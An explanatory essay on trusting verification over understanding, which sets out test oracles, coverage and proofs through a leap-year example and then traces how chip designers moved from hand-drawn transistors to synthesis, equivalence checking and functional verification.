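# Verification-based engineering: trusting tests over understanding, from chip design to AI-written software

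## What does it mean to trust verification instead of understanding?

Verification-based engineering means accepting a design because it passes checks, whether or not anybody has read and understood it. Chip design is the most complete example. Software generates the detailed circuit, and engineers decide whether to manufacture it based on tests and proofs. Since 2025 some software teams have worked similarly with coding agents, AI systems that write, run and revise code over many steps with little human direction. How much trust either practice deserves depends on what a passed check can show, and engineers have fairly settled terms for discussing that.

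### The basic terms

A specification states what a system must do, separate from how it does it. The implementation is the circuit or program that has to satisfy the specification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* gives the example of a phone app that blocks nuisance calls. The specification turns the users' wish to be rid of call centres into requirements: keep a blacklist of numbers, update it every so many days, compare each incoming call with it, and refuse the call if the number is there. Many different programs could meet those requirements. According to the philosopher Raymond Turner, the list of requirements is a specification because it has "correctness jurisdiction" over the app, so that when the two disagree the app is at fault. Turner concedes that this is an idealisation. People do revise specifications, for instance when a requirement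 proves too expensive or does not express what the users wanted.

Verification means checking that an implementation satisfies its specification, by test, proof or inspection. Validation means checking that the specification is what users need. Baylor University's *The Difference Between Verification and Validation in Software Testing* gives computer scientist Barry Boehm's version as two questions: "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" A call blocker that blocks every number on its list, including the user's bank, may pass verification but fail validation. *Verification (glossary)* in SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, reproduces an international standard that also requires "objective evidence" that the system meets its requirements, so an engineer's private conviction is not enough, even if it is well founded.

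To test something is to run it on a chosen input and look at the output. The test oracle is whatever decides whether that output is right. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to a 1978 work by William Howden and compare a real oracle D with a perfect one, the ground truth G. D is sound if D(a) ⇒ G(a), meaning that every behaviour it accepts is right. It is complete if G(a) ⇒ D(a), meaning that it accepts every right behaviour. An oracle that rejects only crashes is complete but far from sound, since it accepts any wrong answer the program gives without crashing. Barr and colleagues point out that nobody has access to G outside trivial cases. Where no automatic oracle is adequate, a person has to judge the outputs, which is slow and expensive.

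Coverage measures how much of a design, or of its planned behaviour, the tests have exercised. It helps engineers find what they have neglected to test. But Reddi and Tschand warn in their course notes on chip verification, *Week 13*, that engineers can only measure coverage of things they have thought of, and that the dangerous bugs tend to lie elsewhere.

### Five grounds for believing that a design works

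An engineer can believe that a design works because they have read and understood it, because it has passed tests, because there is a proof that it works, because they trust the process that produced it, or because it has worked well in use.

Someone who reads a program and can explain why it works has an explanation that extends to inputs nobody has tried, but the explanation may be wrong. The programmer Mark Seemann compares reading code without running it to the introspective philosophy that gave the ancient Greeks the four humours, in *How do you know that your code works?* (2025). His later *Releasing AI-generated software* (2026) is milder, citing research suggesting that code review is among the more effective ways of catching bugs, though it adds that some errors still get past careful and systematic inspection.

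Seemann describes tests as experiments. Each test is a prediction that could fail, and a pass supports the belief that the program works but doesn't prove it. He also wants programmers to see each new test fail before it passes, either by writing the test before the code or by briefly breaking the code, because a test that has only ever passed may not be checking anything.

A proof covers every input that the specification covers, which no practical number of tests can do for most systems. But a system can meet its specification and still fail if the specification is wrong or incomplete. The proof also applies to a mathematical description of the system, so it doesn't rule out manufacturing faults.

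Most programmers trust their compiler, the tool that translates their code into machine instructions, because they trust the process that produced it. They do not inspect its output, but rely on the people who built it and on how they built it. A design can also earn trust through its record in use, if it has run for years under real conditions and its makers have fixed what went wrong. Such a record can be excellent evidence about conditions the design has already met, but a new design doesn't have one. IEEE's *System Verification And Validation* lists inspection, analysis, demonstration and test as the four main verification methods. Trust in the process and a record in use are not among them, though engineers rely on both.

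Real projects combine these grounds for trust. Hoare (1996), in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, surveyed software engineering practice and credited software's reliability to well-managed design review, a wide range of targeted tests, and the steady removal of errors from products already in widespread use. Proof was little used directly in large programs, though Hoare thought it supplied the concepts behind the best practice.

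Nearly all projects have tests, so having them says little about whether engineers rely mainly on tests or on their understanding of the design. One way to find out is to ask whether they would still release the design without one or the other. Suppose a programmer writes a module, understands it, and runs twenty tests to catch slips. Without the tests, the programmer might hesitate but would still have a reason to think the module works. If a coding agent writes the same module and nobody reads it, the decision to release it depends almost entirely on passing the same twenty tests.

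### A program that is wrong about 1900

A small program shows how trusting tests differs from trusting understanding. It takes a year *y* and returns "leap" if *y* is divisible by 4, and "not leap" otherwise. Its author tests it on 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2028, and all four answers are right.

The real rule, given in a user's post on Microsoft's support forum, *excel date calculation bug*, is that a century year is a leap year only if it also divides by 400. The year 2000 was therefore a leap year, but 1900 was not, and the program gets 1900 wrong. The usual measures of code coverage don't reveal this error. They are all at 100%, because the four tests have run every line of the program and produced both possible answers. A checklist of planned behaviour with an entry for century years would show a gap, but only someone who already knew the rule would have added that entry.

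A reader who knows the calendar will see the omission in seconds without having to think of 1900, but one who believes that every fourth year is a leap year will approve the line.

Whether a tester finds the fault depends on which years they try. Of the 200 years from 1900 to 2099, only 1900 exposes it. If the tester picks years at random, each pick misses with probability 199/200, so 100 independent picks all miss with probability (199/200)^100, or about 61%. A tester who deliberately tries century years finds the fault right away. Trying all 200 years also works and is easy here, but most software has far too many possible inputs to try them all.

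Both of those testers also need a correct oracle. If their expected answers come from the belief that every fourth year is a leap year, then the program's wrong answer for 1900 passes too. It is worse if a tester runs the finished program on 1900, sees "leap", and records that as the expected answer. Seemann warns that tests people write after the code can preserve a bug in this way and make it look like a safeguard.

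The prover begins by writing the specification as a formula that must hold for every year:

leap(*y*) ⇔ 4 divides *y*, and (100 does not divide *y* or 400 divides *y*)

The program returns "leap" whenever 4 divides *y*. For a year divisible by 100 but not by 400, the program returns "leap" while the right-hand side is false, so the proof fails. A proof tool could offer 1900 as a counterexample. Once the author adds the exception, the proof succeeds for every year at once, including years no tester would bother to check.

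But if the prover had written the specification as "a year is a leap year if and only if 4 divides it", the proof would have succeeded on the faulty program. Mathematicians have had the same problem with Lean, a system that checks proofs by computer. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Bill Gasarch worries less about bugs in Lean than about people translating a theorem into it incorrectly, so that Lean confirms a different theorem from the one they intended.

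Microsoft Excel has long had this fault. According to Microsoft's *Excel incorrectly assumes that the year 1900 is a leap year*, the early spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 treated 1900 as a leap year, which simplified the program and harmed almost no date calculations. Excel adopted the same assumption so that it could use the same system for numbering dates. Excel is wrong by the calendar but correct under a specification to number the days as Lotus 1-2-3 does. No test or proof can settle which specification Excel should have, because that is a matter of validation and depends on what users need.

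### When checking is cheaper than producing

Relying on checks saves effort only if checking takes less effort than doing the work, or at least less than understanding it. For some problems it takes far less. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of sudoku, where solving a puzzle can be painstaking but checking a completed grid takes seconds. Without knowing how the puzzle was solved, the checker can confirm that the printed clues are unchanged and that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes holds the digits 1 to 9.

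In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes a harder search, for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. No known method is significantly faster than trying every possible group, and there are far too many groups to try. But a computer can easily check a proposed group by looking up its 44,850 pairs. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. It was still open in December 2026, though most computer scientists believe the answer is no.

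Checking a solution can be harder than producing one. The P versus NP question leaves out such cases because it concerns only problems whose solutions are quick to check. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. In practice, a customer who cannot tell whether a program stops can send it back and ask for one that obviously does. This works where the customer can insist on designs that are easy to check, though it means rejecting some that would have worked.

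The AI researcher Jason Wei gives everyday examples of tasks that are easy or hard to check in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. Following someone else's data-processing program can take as long as writing one, and a new diet takes a moment to propose but years to evaluate. His example of easy checking is a website like Instagram, which takes a team years to build but which any layperson can quickly see is working. This seems to overstate what a layperson can check, since they can see that the photographs load but not that private photographs stay private or that the site will cope with heavy traffic. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) makes a more limited claim. It counts code among the things that are easy to check, by compiling and running it, but says that automatic tests can verify larger systems only "to an extent".

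Verification is hard when a program is long and its purpose is vague. If the request was for a site that is "secure and pleasant to use", the checker has to work out what that means before checking anything, and this may be most of the work. Wei notes that once somebody has written test cases with ample coverage, checking any proposed solution is fast. Writing the tests takes effort up front, which is most worthwhile when the same tests can check many attempts, as when a coding agent repeatedly revises its work.

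### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Advocates of trusting checks over understanding often conflate three claims: that people do not need to read every detail, that nobody needs to understand the whole, and that tests alone are enough. The third claim implies the first two, but someone can accept either of those without believing that tests alone are enough.

Few people would dispute that engineers can work without reading every detail. Programmers do not ask where in memory the machine keeps a variable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an argument that abstraction in computing hides such details without destroying them, since some lower level of the system must still handle them. Engineers can usually inspect these details when they have a reason to.

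The claim that nobody needs to understand the whole system is bolder, and reading the code does not settle it. A large team can read every line between them without any member understanding how all the parts interact. Working this way is safe to the extent that the specifications of the parts fit together. Excel again provides a small example where they do not. The *excel date calculation bug* post reports that a worksheet counts 29 days from 1 February to 1 March 1900, while VBA, the programming language built into Excel, counts 28. Each result follows consistently from its own rule about 1900, so only someone who uses both would notice the discrepancy.

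The claim that tests alone are enough has the least support. Chip designers, who leave the detailed circuit to software, use proofs as well as tests. Robert C. Martin, who wrote the programming manual *Clean Code*, announced in July 2026 that he read none of the code his agents wrote, but even he did not rely on tests alone. The constraints he listed, which Seemann quotes, included quality metrics, general quality-assurance procedures and mutation testing, in which a tool plants faults in the code to see whether the tests detect them. He has since retreated from part of that approach. Seemann himself sees no inherent barrier to software that AI systems write and check without human readers, but he also says that the most common mistake in careful testing is leaving out a test, and that programmers may not realise it is missing. Someone who understands the problem has to decide which tests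 to write and what the right answers are. Reddi and Tschand make a similar point about proof in chip design, which they say moves the need for expertise from writing correct implementations to writing correct specifications.

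## How did chip designers stop reading their own circuits?

Chip designers handed the detail of their circuits to software in stages, between about 1970 and the early 1990s. At each stage they stopped looking at some of that detail and relied on another kind of check, which was often already in place. Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2016) recall in *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* that Intel typically automated checking at a given level of detail long before it automated design at that level.

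### Drawing every transistor

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004, went on sale in 1971. It contains about 2,300 transistors, the electrical switches that make up a digital circuit, and people drew every one. Federico Faggin, who led the design, recalls in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Federico Faggin* (2006) that he sketched the cells freehand on squared paper and gave them to draftsmen to fit into a drawing of the whole chip. According to *history of 4004*, by Faggin, Hoff and colleagues, that drawing was in coloured pencil on plastic sheet, at 500 times actual size. Somebody then cut the shapes for each layer of the chip out of rubylith, a red film on clear plastic, and a camera shrank them to make the mask for printing that layer onto silicon.

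Faggin points out that each of these translations could add errors, because people did the translating. The draftsmen also couldn't copy part of a drawing, so for a companion chip, the 4003, they had to draw and check each of ten nearly identical cells. People checked the work by eye. Masatoshi Shima, an engineer from the Japanese calculator company that had ordered the chips, helped check the logic, the layout and the rubylith, according to EEJournal. Intel's co-founder Noyce would wander in and join him, according to The Chip Letter's *Robert Noyce And The Road To El Dorado*. Intel could have simulated more of the circuit on a rented computer but thought it too expensive, so Faggin did most of his calculations with a slide rule.

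It worked. The first 4004 wafers failed, but only because the factory had left out a layer, and the next batch had two minor bugs. But chips grew quickly, from 29,000 transistors in Intel's 8086 of 1978 to 1.2 million in its 486 of 1989. Two or three draftsmen had needed about three and a half months to lay out the 4004. At the same rate per transistor, the 486 would have taken them about 150 years.

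### Simpler rules for layout

The shapes on a chip have to obey design rules, which set the narrowest wires and gaps that a factory can print reliably. In the 1970s, the rules for a single manufacturing process often ran to 40 pages or more, and layout designers used every one of them to make their circuits smaller. In *Reminiscences of the VLSI Revolution*, Conway (2012) describes how she set out to simplify the rules at Xerox's research centre PARC with Carver Mead of Caltech.

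In 1977 she rewrote the rules as ratios, making every dimension a multiple of one length, λ (lambda), which could differ from factory to factory. Metal wires, for instance, had to be at least 3λ wide and 3λ apart. The factory run for her students at MIT in 1978 used a λ of 3 micrometres, so the narrowest metal wire allowed was 9 micrometres wide. A run for twelve universities a year later used a λ of 2.5 micrometres, which reduced that minimum to 7.5, but the same drawing would have worked for both runs.

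The new rules filled two pages. Designers stopped squeezing their layouts by hand and no longer had to know much about the factory. The rules were also much easier to check with a program, or by eye, as the MIT students did because their software was primitive. But a design could obey the rules and still be wrong, because they covered the width and spacing of wires and not where the wires went. One of the students, Guy Steele, designed a processor for the programming language Lisp that didn't quite work because of three small wiring errors.

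Some of Conway's colleagues at PARC dismissed all this as toy designs made with toy tools. When she offered in 1979 to get chips made for students across the country, a senior academic told PARC's director that she was "crazy" and that he should cancel the project. The director let it go ahead, and 124 designers got their packaged chips 29 days after the design deadline. This account comes from Conway herself. According to Tech Design Forum's *DATE*, some of the method's core assumptions were wrong, but the textbook she wrote with Mead remains a key guide to chip design. The book, *Introduction to VLSI Systems*, is usually dated 1980, though students were already using it in autumn 1979.

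### From drawings to text

Mead and Conway's students still drew their circuits, but engineers elsewhere were starting to describe circuits in text. A digital chip stores bits in registers. On each tick of a clock, the registers take on new values that the logic between them has computed from the old ones. A register-transfer level (RTL) description states in text what value each register takes next, but not which gates (small circuits for operations such as AND and NOT) will compute it.

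At Intel, RTL began as a description of circuits that already existed. In 1978, engineers working on the 8087 arithmetic chip read through its transistor diagrams and wrote a program that behaved the same way, so that they could debug the instructions stored on the chip. For the 80286, released in 1982, engineers reversed the order. They wrote the RTL first, translated it by hand into schematics (diagrams of gates and transistors), then simulated both and compared them signal by signal on every clock tick. Gelsinger and colleagues remember this as laborious, and every change had to be made in both versions. A mismatch on the 8087 had meant that the RTL described the chip incorrectly. On the 80286, the RTL had what Raymond Turner calls "correctness jurisdiction" over the schematic, so a mismatch presumably meant that the schematic was wrong.

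There was resistance here too, some of it for good technical reasons. Intel's layout staff preferred diagrams of transistors to diagrams of gates, because transistors matched what they had to draw. When Intel tried a gate-level simulator in the mid-1970s, the simulator's standard gates did not fit the clever transistor circuits in the 8086, and it gave users too many irrelevant warnings. Such circuits became less worthwhile in the 1980s, when Intel moved to CMOS, a type of circuit that suits standard gates.

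Phil Moorby, who designed Verilog, the language that came to dominate RTL, told the Computer History Museum (2013) that he and a colleague worked out its basics around Christmas 1983 at Gateway Design Automation. Semiconductor Engineering's *Verilog HDL And Its Ancestors And Descendants* dates its creation to 1984 and its first sale to 1985, and reports that by 2018 about 80% of chip design teams used it or its successor, SystemVerilog. Moorby built Verilog for simulation, and software that turned it into gates came later. Gateway then had to agree with the company that made that software on details such as how to handle expressions that mix numbers of different lengths, so that the manufactured circuit would match the one engineers had tested.

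Designers spent less time looking at gates after they moved to text, but the change probably helped them understand their designs. According to a first-hand recollection in Electronic Design's *A Look Back At Verilog* (2002), the main benefit was compactness, because designers could see more of a design on one screen and so debug it faster.

### Software that chooses the gates

Logic synthesis is the automatic translation of RTL into a netlist, a list of gates and the connections between them. IBM had software to check gates designed by hand before it had software to generate them. The Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John Darringer* (2010) describes how the designers of IBM's 3081 mainframe in the late 1970s first wrote flow charts of what each chip should do, then worked out the gates by hand. They complained of having to design the machine twice. A program then proved mathematically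 that the gates and the flow charts were equivalent. Darringer, an IBM researcher, wondered why a program could not generate the gates as well.

Several managers told Darringer that people had tried and that it couldn't be done. The known methods flattened a circuit into two layers of gates, but signals on IBM's chips passed through 20 or 30 layers, and flattening that many produced an impossibly large circuit. His program instead made a crude translation, then improved it with many small rewrites, none of which changed what the circuit did.

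On one of the first three chips, the program used one circuit fewer than the human designer had. The designer was very sceptical and read all 20 or 25 pages of the generated diagrams. He complained that they were unreadable, partly because the software had made up the names in them, but he eventually agreed with the result. Soon afterwards, the manager of a late and understaffed project decided to try synthesis on its 100 chips, and the program produced 96 of them. At 20 or 25 pages per chip, the diagrams would have filled around 2,000 pages. The designers on that project still looked at the output, since Darringer remembers them asking why his program was "generating this junk".

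A group at General Electric took synthesis to the wider industry. In an early trial on an existing design of about 70 gates, the generated netlist was 30% smaller and 30% faster than the manual one, according to *Technology X*, a team member's account in Electronic Design. The circuit was tiny and the figures come from people with a product to sell, but the team reports the same pattern over months of further tests. Aart de Geus and others from the group founded Synopsys in 1986. Their synthesis program, Design Compiler, came out in 1987 according to Wong, Patel and Kondojjala (2026), in *The EDA Primer*, or in 1988 according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan. The museum adds that early users needed some skill to write RTL that such tools could handle.

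Intel, meanwhile, was developing its own system with researchers at Berkeley. For the 486, it aimed to go from RTL to finished layout with no hand-drawn schematics. The manager in charge, Gene Hill, asked whether code written by students would be reliable enough for a real product, and decided to take the risk. But Intel used the system only for the control logic, the irregular and tedious part of the chip. Its engineers still designed by hand the data path, which does the arithmetic, to make it small and fast.

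### Software that places them

The gates in a netlist still have to be placed on the chip. Automatic placement became practical with standard cells, which are ready-made layouts of individual gates, all the same height so that they fit together in rows. Using them meant giving up the custom transistors that Intel's designers took pride in. Every project group wanted some cells of its own, and Gelsinger and colleagues describe creating a common library as one of the most difficult and political assignments in the company.

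Intel first used automatic placement on a large scale for the control logic of the 386, which came out in 1985 with 275,000 transistors. The placement program, TimberWolf, used simulated annealing, a method that makes random changes to the arrangement, such as swapping two cells, and keeps those that improve a score based on factors such as wire length. Early on it also accepts many changes that make the score worse, to avoid getting stuck with a mediocre arrangement, and it gradually becomes stricter. Other programs then routed the wires. Nobody could say why a particular cell had ended up where it did, except that the arrangement as a whole scored well. Gelsinger and colleagues admit that the method seemed "rather chaotic at best", and many people were sceptical until they saw the results. A separate program checked that the wires on the finished chip made the right connections.

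Designers saved a great deal of labour. In a script for a demonstration at Xerox PARC, Monier (1988) describes a circuit of 170,000 transistors, built from standard components, that one person implemented in a month.

### A selector, from Verilog to gates

A two-input selector is small enough to follow through the whole process. It has two data inputs, *a* and *b*, and a control input *s*. Its output *y* copies *a* when *s* is 0 and *b* when *s* is 1. In Verilog, this takes one line:

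```
assign y = s ? b : a;
```

The part after the equals sign means "if *s* is 1, then *b*, otherwise *a*". Synthesis first turns this into logic. The output should be 1 if *b* and *s* are both 1, or if *a* is 1 and *s* is 0:

*y* = (*b* AND *s*) OR (*a* AND NOT *s*)

A direct translation would use one NOT gate, two ANDs and an OR. In CMOS, however, it is cheaper to use NAND gates, which output 0 only when both inputs are 1. Intel's system for the 486 likewise reduced logic to generic NAND gates before picking real gates from the library. "*p* OR *q*" is the same as "(NOT *p*) NAND (NOT *q*)", so the software can replace both ANDs and the OR with NANDs:

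```
n1 = NOT s
n2 = a NAND n1
n3 = b NAND s
y  = n2 NAND n3
```

These four lines are a netlist, though real ones use a more formal notation. They describe 14 transistors in ordinary CMOS. The software generated the names *n1*, *n2* and *n3*, which are like those that annoyed the designer at IBM. With a little effort, a reader can still see that this is a selector. The selector would be much harder to find in a netlist of several million gates, where the software may have merged it with neighbouring logic or used one gate for several functions.

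### Proving that the two versions agree

Equivalence checking uses a computer to prove that two descriptions of a circuit always behave alike. For the selector, the checking program joins the inputs of the two versions, so that both receive the same *a*, *b* and *s*, and feeds the two outputs into an XOR gate, which outputs 1 only when its inputs differ. A solver, which is a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true, then looks for values of *a*, *b* and *s* that make the XOR gate output 1. If it finds some, the two versions disagree on those values. If it proves that there are none, the versions are equivalent.

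The solver could try all eight combinations of inputs, but it can also reason by cases. Suppose *s* is 0. The RTL gives *a*. In the netlist, *n1* is 1, so *n2* is NOT *a*. *n3* is 1 whatever *b* is, so *y* is *a*. If *s* is 1, then *n2* is 1 and *n3* is NOT *b*, so both versions give *b*. The two versions agree in both cases, which completes the proof.

This kind of reasoning becomes essential with larger circuits. A selector between two 32-bit numbers has 65 inputs, which gives about 3.7 × 10^19 combinations. A computer trying a billion per second would need more than 1,000 years to test them all, but the same two cases still cover every combination.

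If a bug in the synthesis program swapped *s* and *n1*, the netlist would pick the wrong input every time. The solver might then return *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *s* = 0, for which the RTL gives 1 and the netlist gives 0. A tester could easily miss this fault, because *a* and *b* are equal in half of the eight combinations, so the output is correct either way.

Real chips also have registers, so their outputs depend on earlier inputs. Engineers usually pair each register in the RTL with one in the netlist and compare only the logic between registers. Intel used a version of this method on the 1993 Pentium, whose arithmetic circuits its engineers still drew by hand from the RTL. They had been comparing the drawings with the RTL by simulation, which took huge amounts of computing and still missed bugs. Gadi Singer, who co-wrote the Intel history, used software to extract the logic from the drawings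 and convert both that logic and the RTL into a canonical form, which is identical for all equivalent circuits. Engineers no longer had to write tests for this comparison, and it ran in a fraction of the time.

No known method can quickly compare every pair of circuits. Equivalence checkers can handle large chips partly because a netlist usually keeps much of the structure of its RTL, so they can prove the two equivalent piece by piece. The checkers have bugs of their own, and Synopsys sells both the leading synthesis program and one of the standard checkers. Still, a wrong netlist gets through only if the checker misses the specific mistake that synthesis made, which should be rare as long as the two programs don't share the faulty code. Wong and colleagues report that engineers repeat the check after every major transformation of the netlist, including late repairs.

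Equivalence checking cannot catch a mistake in the RTL, just as the leap-year proof could not catch a wrong rule. If the engineer had swapped *a* and *b* in the Verilog, the netlist would still have passed.

### Timing, rules and wiring

Reddi and Tschand point out that equivalence checking also cannot account for physical effects that appear only in layout or manufacture. Engineers use other programs to check the generated detail for these effects.

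Static timing analysis adds up the delays along every path between registers to check that signals arrive before the clock tick when they are read and do not change too soon after it. The selector's longest path runs from *s* through three gates. If each gate took 10 picoseconds (an illustrative figure), the path would take 30 of the 200 picoseconds between ticks of a 5 GHz clock. Delays in the wires would add to this, and on the most advanced chips they are longer than gate delays.

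Before Intel used static timing analysis, it found most of the slow paths in the 80286 only after manufacture. Engineers ran the finished chip and lengthened one clock tick at a time until the failure went away. Other companies that made the 80286 soon found ways to speed it up, and that pressure led Intel to adopt static timing analysis. IBM was already using it for the 3081. Darringer told the Computer History Museum that static timing analysis covers all the paths, including any that engineers never simulate. It also let IBM's simulations of what the chip did ignore delays, which made them at least a hundred times faster.

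Design-rule checking compares the shapes in the layout with the factory's rules. Conway had cut those rules to two pages, but the manuals for today's most advanced processes exceed 1,000 pages, according to Wong and colleagues. Designers can follow that many rules only because software checks the layout against them.

A third program extracts the transistors and wires from the finished layout, reconstructs the circuit they form, and checks that it matches the netlist, which describes the circuit the designers intended. This check would probably have caught Steele's three wiring errors. Xerox PARC had all three kinds of check by 1988, according to Monier's script.

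### What engineers still read

Engineers stopped reading only the outputs of translation steps, which a machine can compare with their sources. The netlist has to match the RTL, and the layout has to match the netlist. But engineers write the RTL itself from block diagrams and documents in ordinary language, and no equivalence checker can determine whether they understood those correctly.

Chip designers still write RTL, read it and argue over it. Gelsinger and colleagues noted in 2016 that it remained the starting point for processor design and that no higher-level synthesis had replaced it. One dispute from the 486 project, about which of two storage circuits to use for registers, was still going on. Ten years later, Wong and colleagues report that writing and verifying RTL takes up most of the engineering hours in a chip project. Once a team is satisfied with the RTL, they formally freeze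 it, and any later change needs a strict review.

But the engineers on a project haven't necessarily read all of its RTL. According to Wong and colleagues, only about 20 to 30% of the RTL in most large chips is custom. The rest comes from earlier designs or from suppliers such as Arm, which sell blocks they have already verified. A company that buys a processor core from Arm relies largely on Arm's engineers to have read and tested it properly.

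## How is a chip checked before manufacture, and how often does that succeed?

Equivalence checking can prove that a chip's gates match its RTL, but not that the RTL does what the chip is meant to do. Checking the latter, which engineers call functional verification, takes up about half of the time spent on chip projects, according to a 2026 survey by Wilson Research Group and Siemens EDA, which sells verification tools. Even so, only 5% of the respondents who worked on manufactured chips said the first version had been good enough for production.

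### A plan, a second team and a reference model

Suppose a chip contains a queue with room for eight items. One part of the chip adds items and another removes them in order of arrival, sometimes on the same clock tick. The specification requires a full queue to accept a new item if another leaves on the same tick, because that frees a place. The designer overlooks this case and writes RTL that rejects any item arriving while the queue is full, so the chip loses an item it should have accepted.

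Verification starts with a plan that lists what the circuit must do and the situations where it might fail. For the queue, these might include removing an item when it is empty, adding one when it is full, adding and removing items at the same time, and resetting the chip while the queue is half full. Engineers need to write the plan from the specification, because a plan based on the RTL would leave out whatever the designer forgot.

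The people who check the RTL are often not the people who wrote it. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) reports that a new Intel processor typically took more than 500 engineers two to three years, and that the checkers had their own organisation within the project and started work at the same time as the designers. A designer who has misread the specification would probably repeat the mistake when writing tests. But a separate team gives little protection if both teams copy from the same source. On the Core i7, the RTL and the specification that engineers used to check it both reused material from an earlier project, and both left out a change that Intel had meant to make, a mistake that only tests of the whole chip exposed.

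The test oracle is usually a reference model, a separate program that computes what the circuit should do. For the queue, it could be an ordinary list in a few lines of software. The model doesn't have to be small or fast like a circuit, so it can be much simpler than the RTL. Intel had a reference model for the whole processor and another for each of its main blocks, called clusters. A test program sends the same inputs to the RTL and the model and compares the results. If the results differ, either the RTL or the model may be wrong, and somebody has to find out which. If both contain the same mistake, the test passes.

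### Too many inputs to try

An adder that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible input pairs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Testing them all at a billion a second would take about 10^22 years, several hundred billion times the age of the universe. Kaivola and colleagues give the example of a floating-point instruction (one for numbers with fractional parts) that takes two 80-bit inputs. It has 2^160 possible pairs, about four billion times as many as the adder.

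The output of these circuits at least depends only on the current inputs. The queue's behavior depends on everything that has happened since the last reset, so a tester could keep inventing new input sequences forever.

Engineers also cannot simulate a whole processor at anything like a billion tests a second. Intel's simulation of the full Core i7 ran at two or three clock ticks per second, while the real chip ran at 2.66 billion. Simulating one second of the chip's operation on one machine would have taken roughly 30 to 40 years. Intel used a large server farm, but according to Kaivola and colleagues, all its simulation before manufacture covered no more than a few minutes of running time on one real processor.

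### Random tests with a bias

Engineers can't test every possible input, so they use constrained random testing, in which a program generates random inputs within limits they set. The limits keep the inputs valid and make difficult cases more common.

Purely random inputs can miss simple faults. Suppose the 64-bit adder fails only when a carry starts at the lowest bit and travels through all the others, as when it adds 1 to a number whose bits are all 1. Two random numbers produce such a carry with probability 1/4 × (1/2)^63, or about 1 in 3.7 × 10^19. At a billion tests a second, the fault would take more than 1,000 years to appear on average. But if the generator chooses each input from a list of ten extreme values half the time, and the list includes those two numbers, they come up together about once in 200 tests.

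The queue test needs a different bias. If the test program adds an item on 10% of ticks and removes one on 50%, the queue almost never fills up. If it adds on 90% and removes on 10%, the queue is full most of the time and soon loses an item.

The comparison with the reference model will not reveal this fault until the eighth removal from now, because the model still holds the lost item behind seven older ones, which the RTL also holds. An assertion would catch the fault at once. Assertions are statements about how signals must behave over time, such as "if an item leaves on this tick, the queue accepts any item that arrives on it". The simulator checks each assertion on every tick and reports the first failure. *LLM-Assisted Circuit Verification*, a survey by Liu, Lu and colleagues, describes writing assertions by hand as laborious and requiring expertise in both hardware and temporal logic.

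Intel's engineers wrote more than 12,000 tests of the instruction set for the Pentium 4, which launched in 2000. They were surprised when coverage data showed that the tests exercised less than 10% of the possible paths through the chip's built-in code. The simulation ran at only about three clock ticks per second, so the test writers had set up memory to avoid certain slow operations. When the engineers changed the tests to include those operations, they found several new bugs.

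Testers use coverage partly to look for problems they haven't thought of. Kaivola and colleagues explain that they list every interesting situation they can think of and try to reach each one with random inputs, hoping to reach most of the situations they didn't list along the way. They warn against choosing inputs by hand to hit a particular target. A handwritten test could cover one entry in the plan by filling the queue once, then adding and removing an item at the same time. Random tests would reach the same situation by many routes and test many other situations too.

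Engineers also find bugs by reading the code. Intel recorded 7,855 logic bugs in the Pentium 4 before first manufacturing it, and people inspecting the code found 1,554 of them, about a fifth. Simulation found 5,809. Proofs, equivalence checking and a few minor methods found the other 492.

### Proving chosen properties

Formal verification means proving mathematically, by computer or with its help, that a design has a stated property. A useful property of the queue is that it never holds more than eight items. The queue is empty after a reset, and the RTL adds an item only if there are fewer than eight. So if the property is true on one tick, it is also true on the next, and therefore it is always true, whatever the inputs. Engineers call a property they can prove this way an inductive invariant. The invariant for the Core i7's execution cluster, which carries out the processor's calculations,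 had about 800 parts.

The faulty queue passes this proof because it loses items but never holds too many. To find the fault, somebody has to think of the right property, such as that the queue never rejects an item on a tick when another leaves. A proof tool would then quickly produce a counterexample.

Proof works well for the adder. A simple adder works like column addition on paper, where each position takes two input bits and a carry from the position to its right. That gives eight cases for each of 64 positions, or 512 in all. If every position handles its eight cases correctly, the whole adder is correct for all 2^128 pairs of inputs. Fast adders have more complicated circuits for the carries and need longer proofs.

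### Emulation and sign-off

Software runs extremely slowly on a simulated processor, so engineers also use emulation, in which special hardware imitates the future chip. A related method, prototyping, often uses FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Siemens and NVIDIA said they had captured tens of trillions of clock cycles of an unmanufactured design within days (Knowles, 2026, *Siemens, NVIDIA hit chip verification milestone for AI*). A finished chip running at 2 GHz would run ten trillion cycles in less than an hour and a half.

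Sign-off is the decision, based on agreed checks, that a design may go to the factory. For the Pentium 4, Intel's engineers drew up an extensive list of criteria more than a year in advance. They roughly gauged the state of the design from the amount of simulation they had run, the bugs they were finding, and their coverage, meaning the share of specified conditions their tests had reached. When they sent the design off, their tests had reached almost 90% of about 2.5 million conditions within single units, and 75% of more than 250,000 conditions involving several units.

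Intel signed off on designs without assuming they were free of bugs. According to Kaivola and colleagues, the aim was a chip healthy enough for the next stage, which typically meant that it could boot an operating system and run some useful software. Engineers usually spent another 9 to 12 months working on the manufactured chips. These ran about a billion times faster than the simulation, but engineers could see much less of what was happening inside them.

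### The Pentium division fault

In 1994, customers learned that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes made errors in division. The standard example is 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, which *Pentium FDIV flaw* (Nicely, 2011) credits to the engineer Tim Coe. The correct answer is 1.33382045, but a faulty Pentium gave 1.33373907. Multiplying the faulty answer by 3,145,727 gives a number 256 less than 4,195,835.

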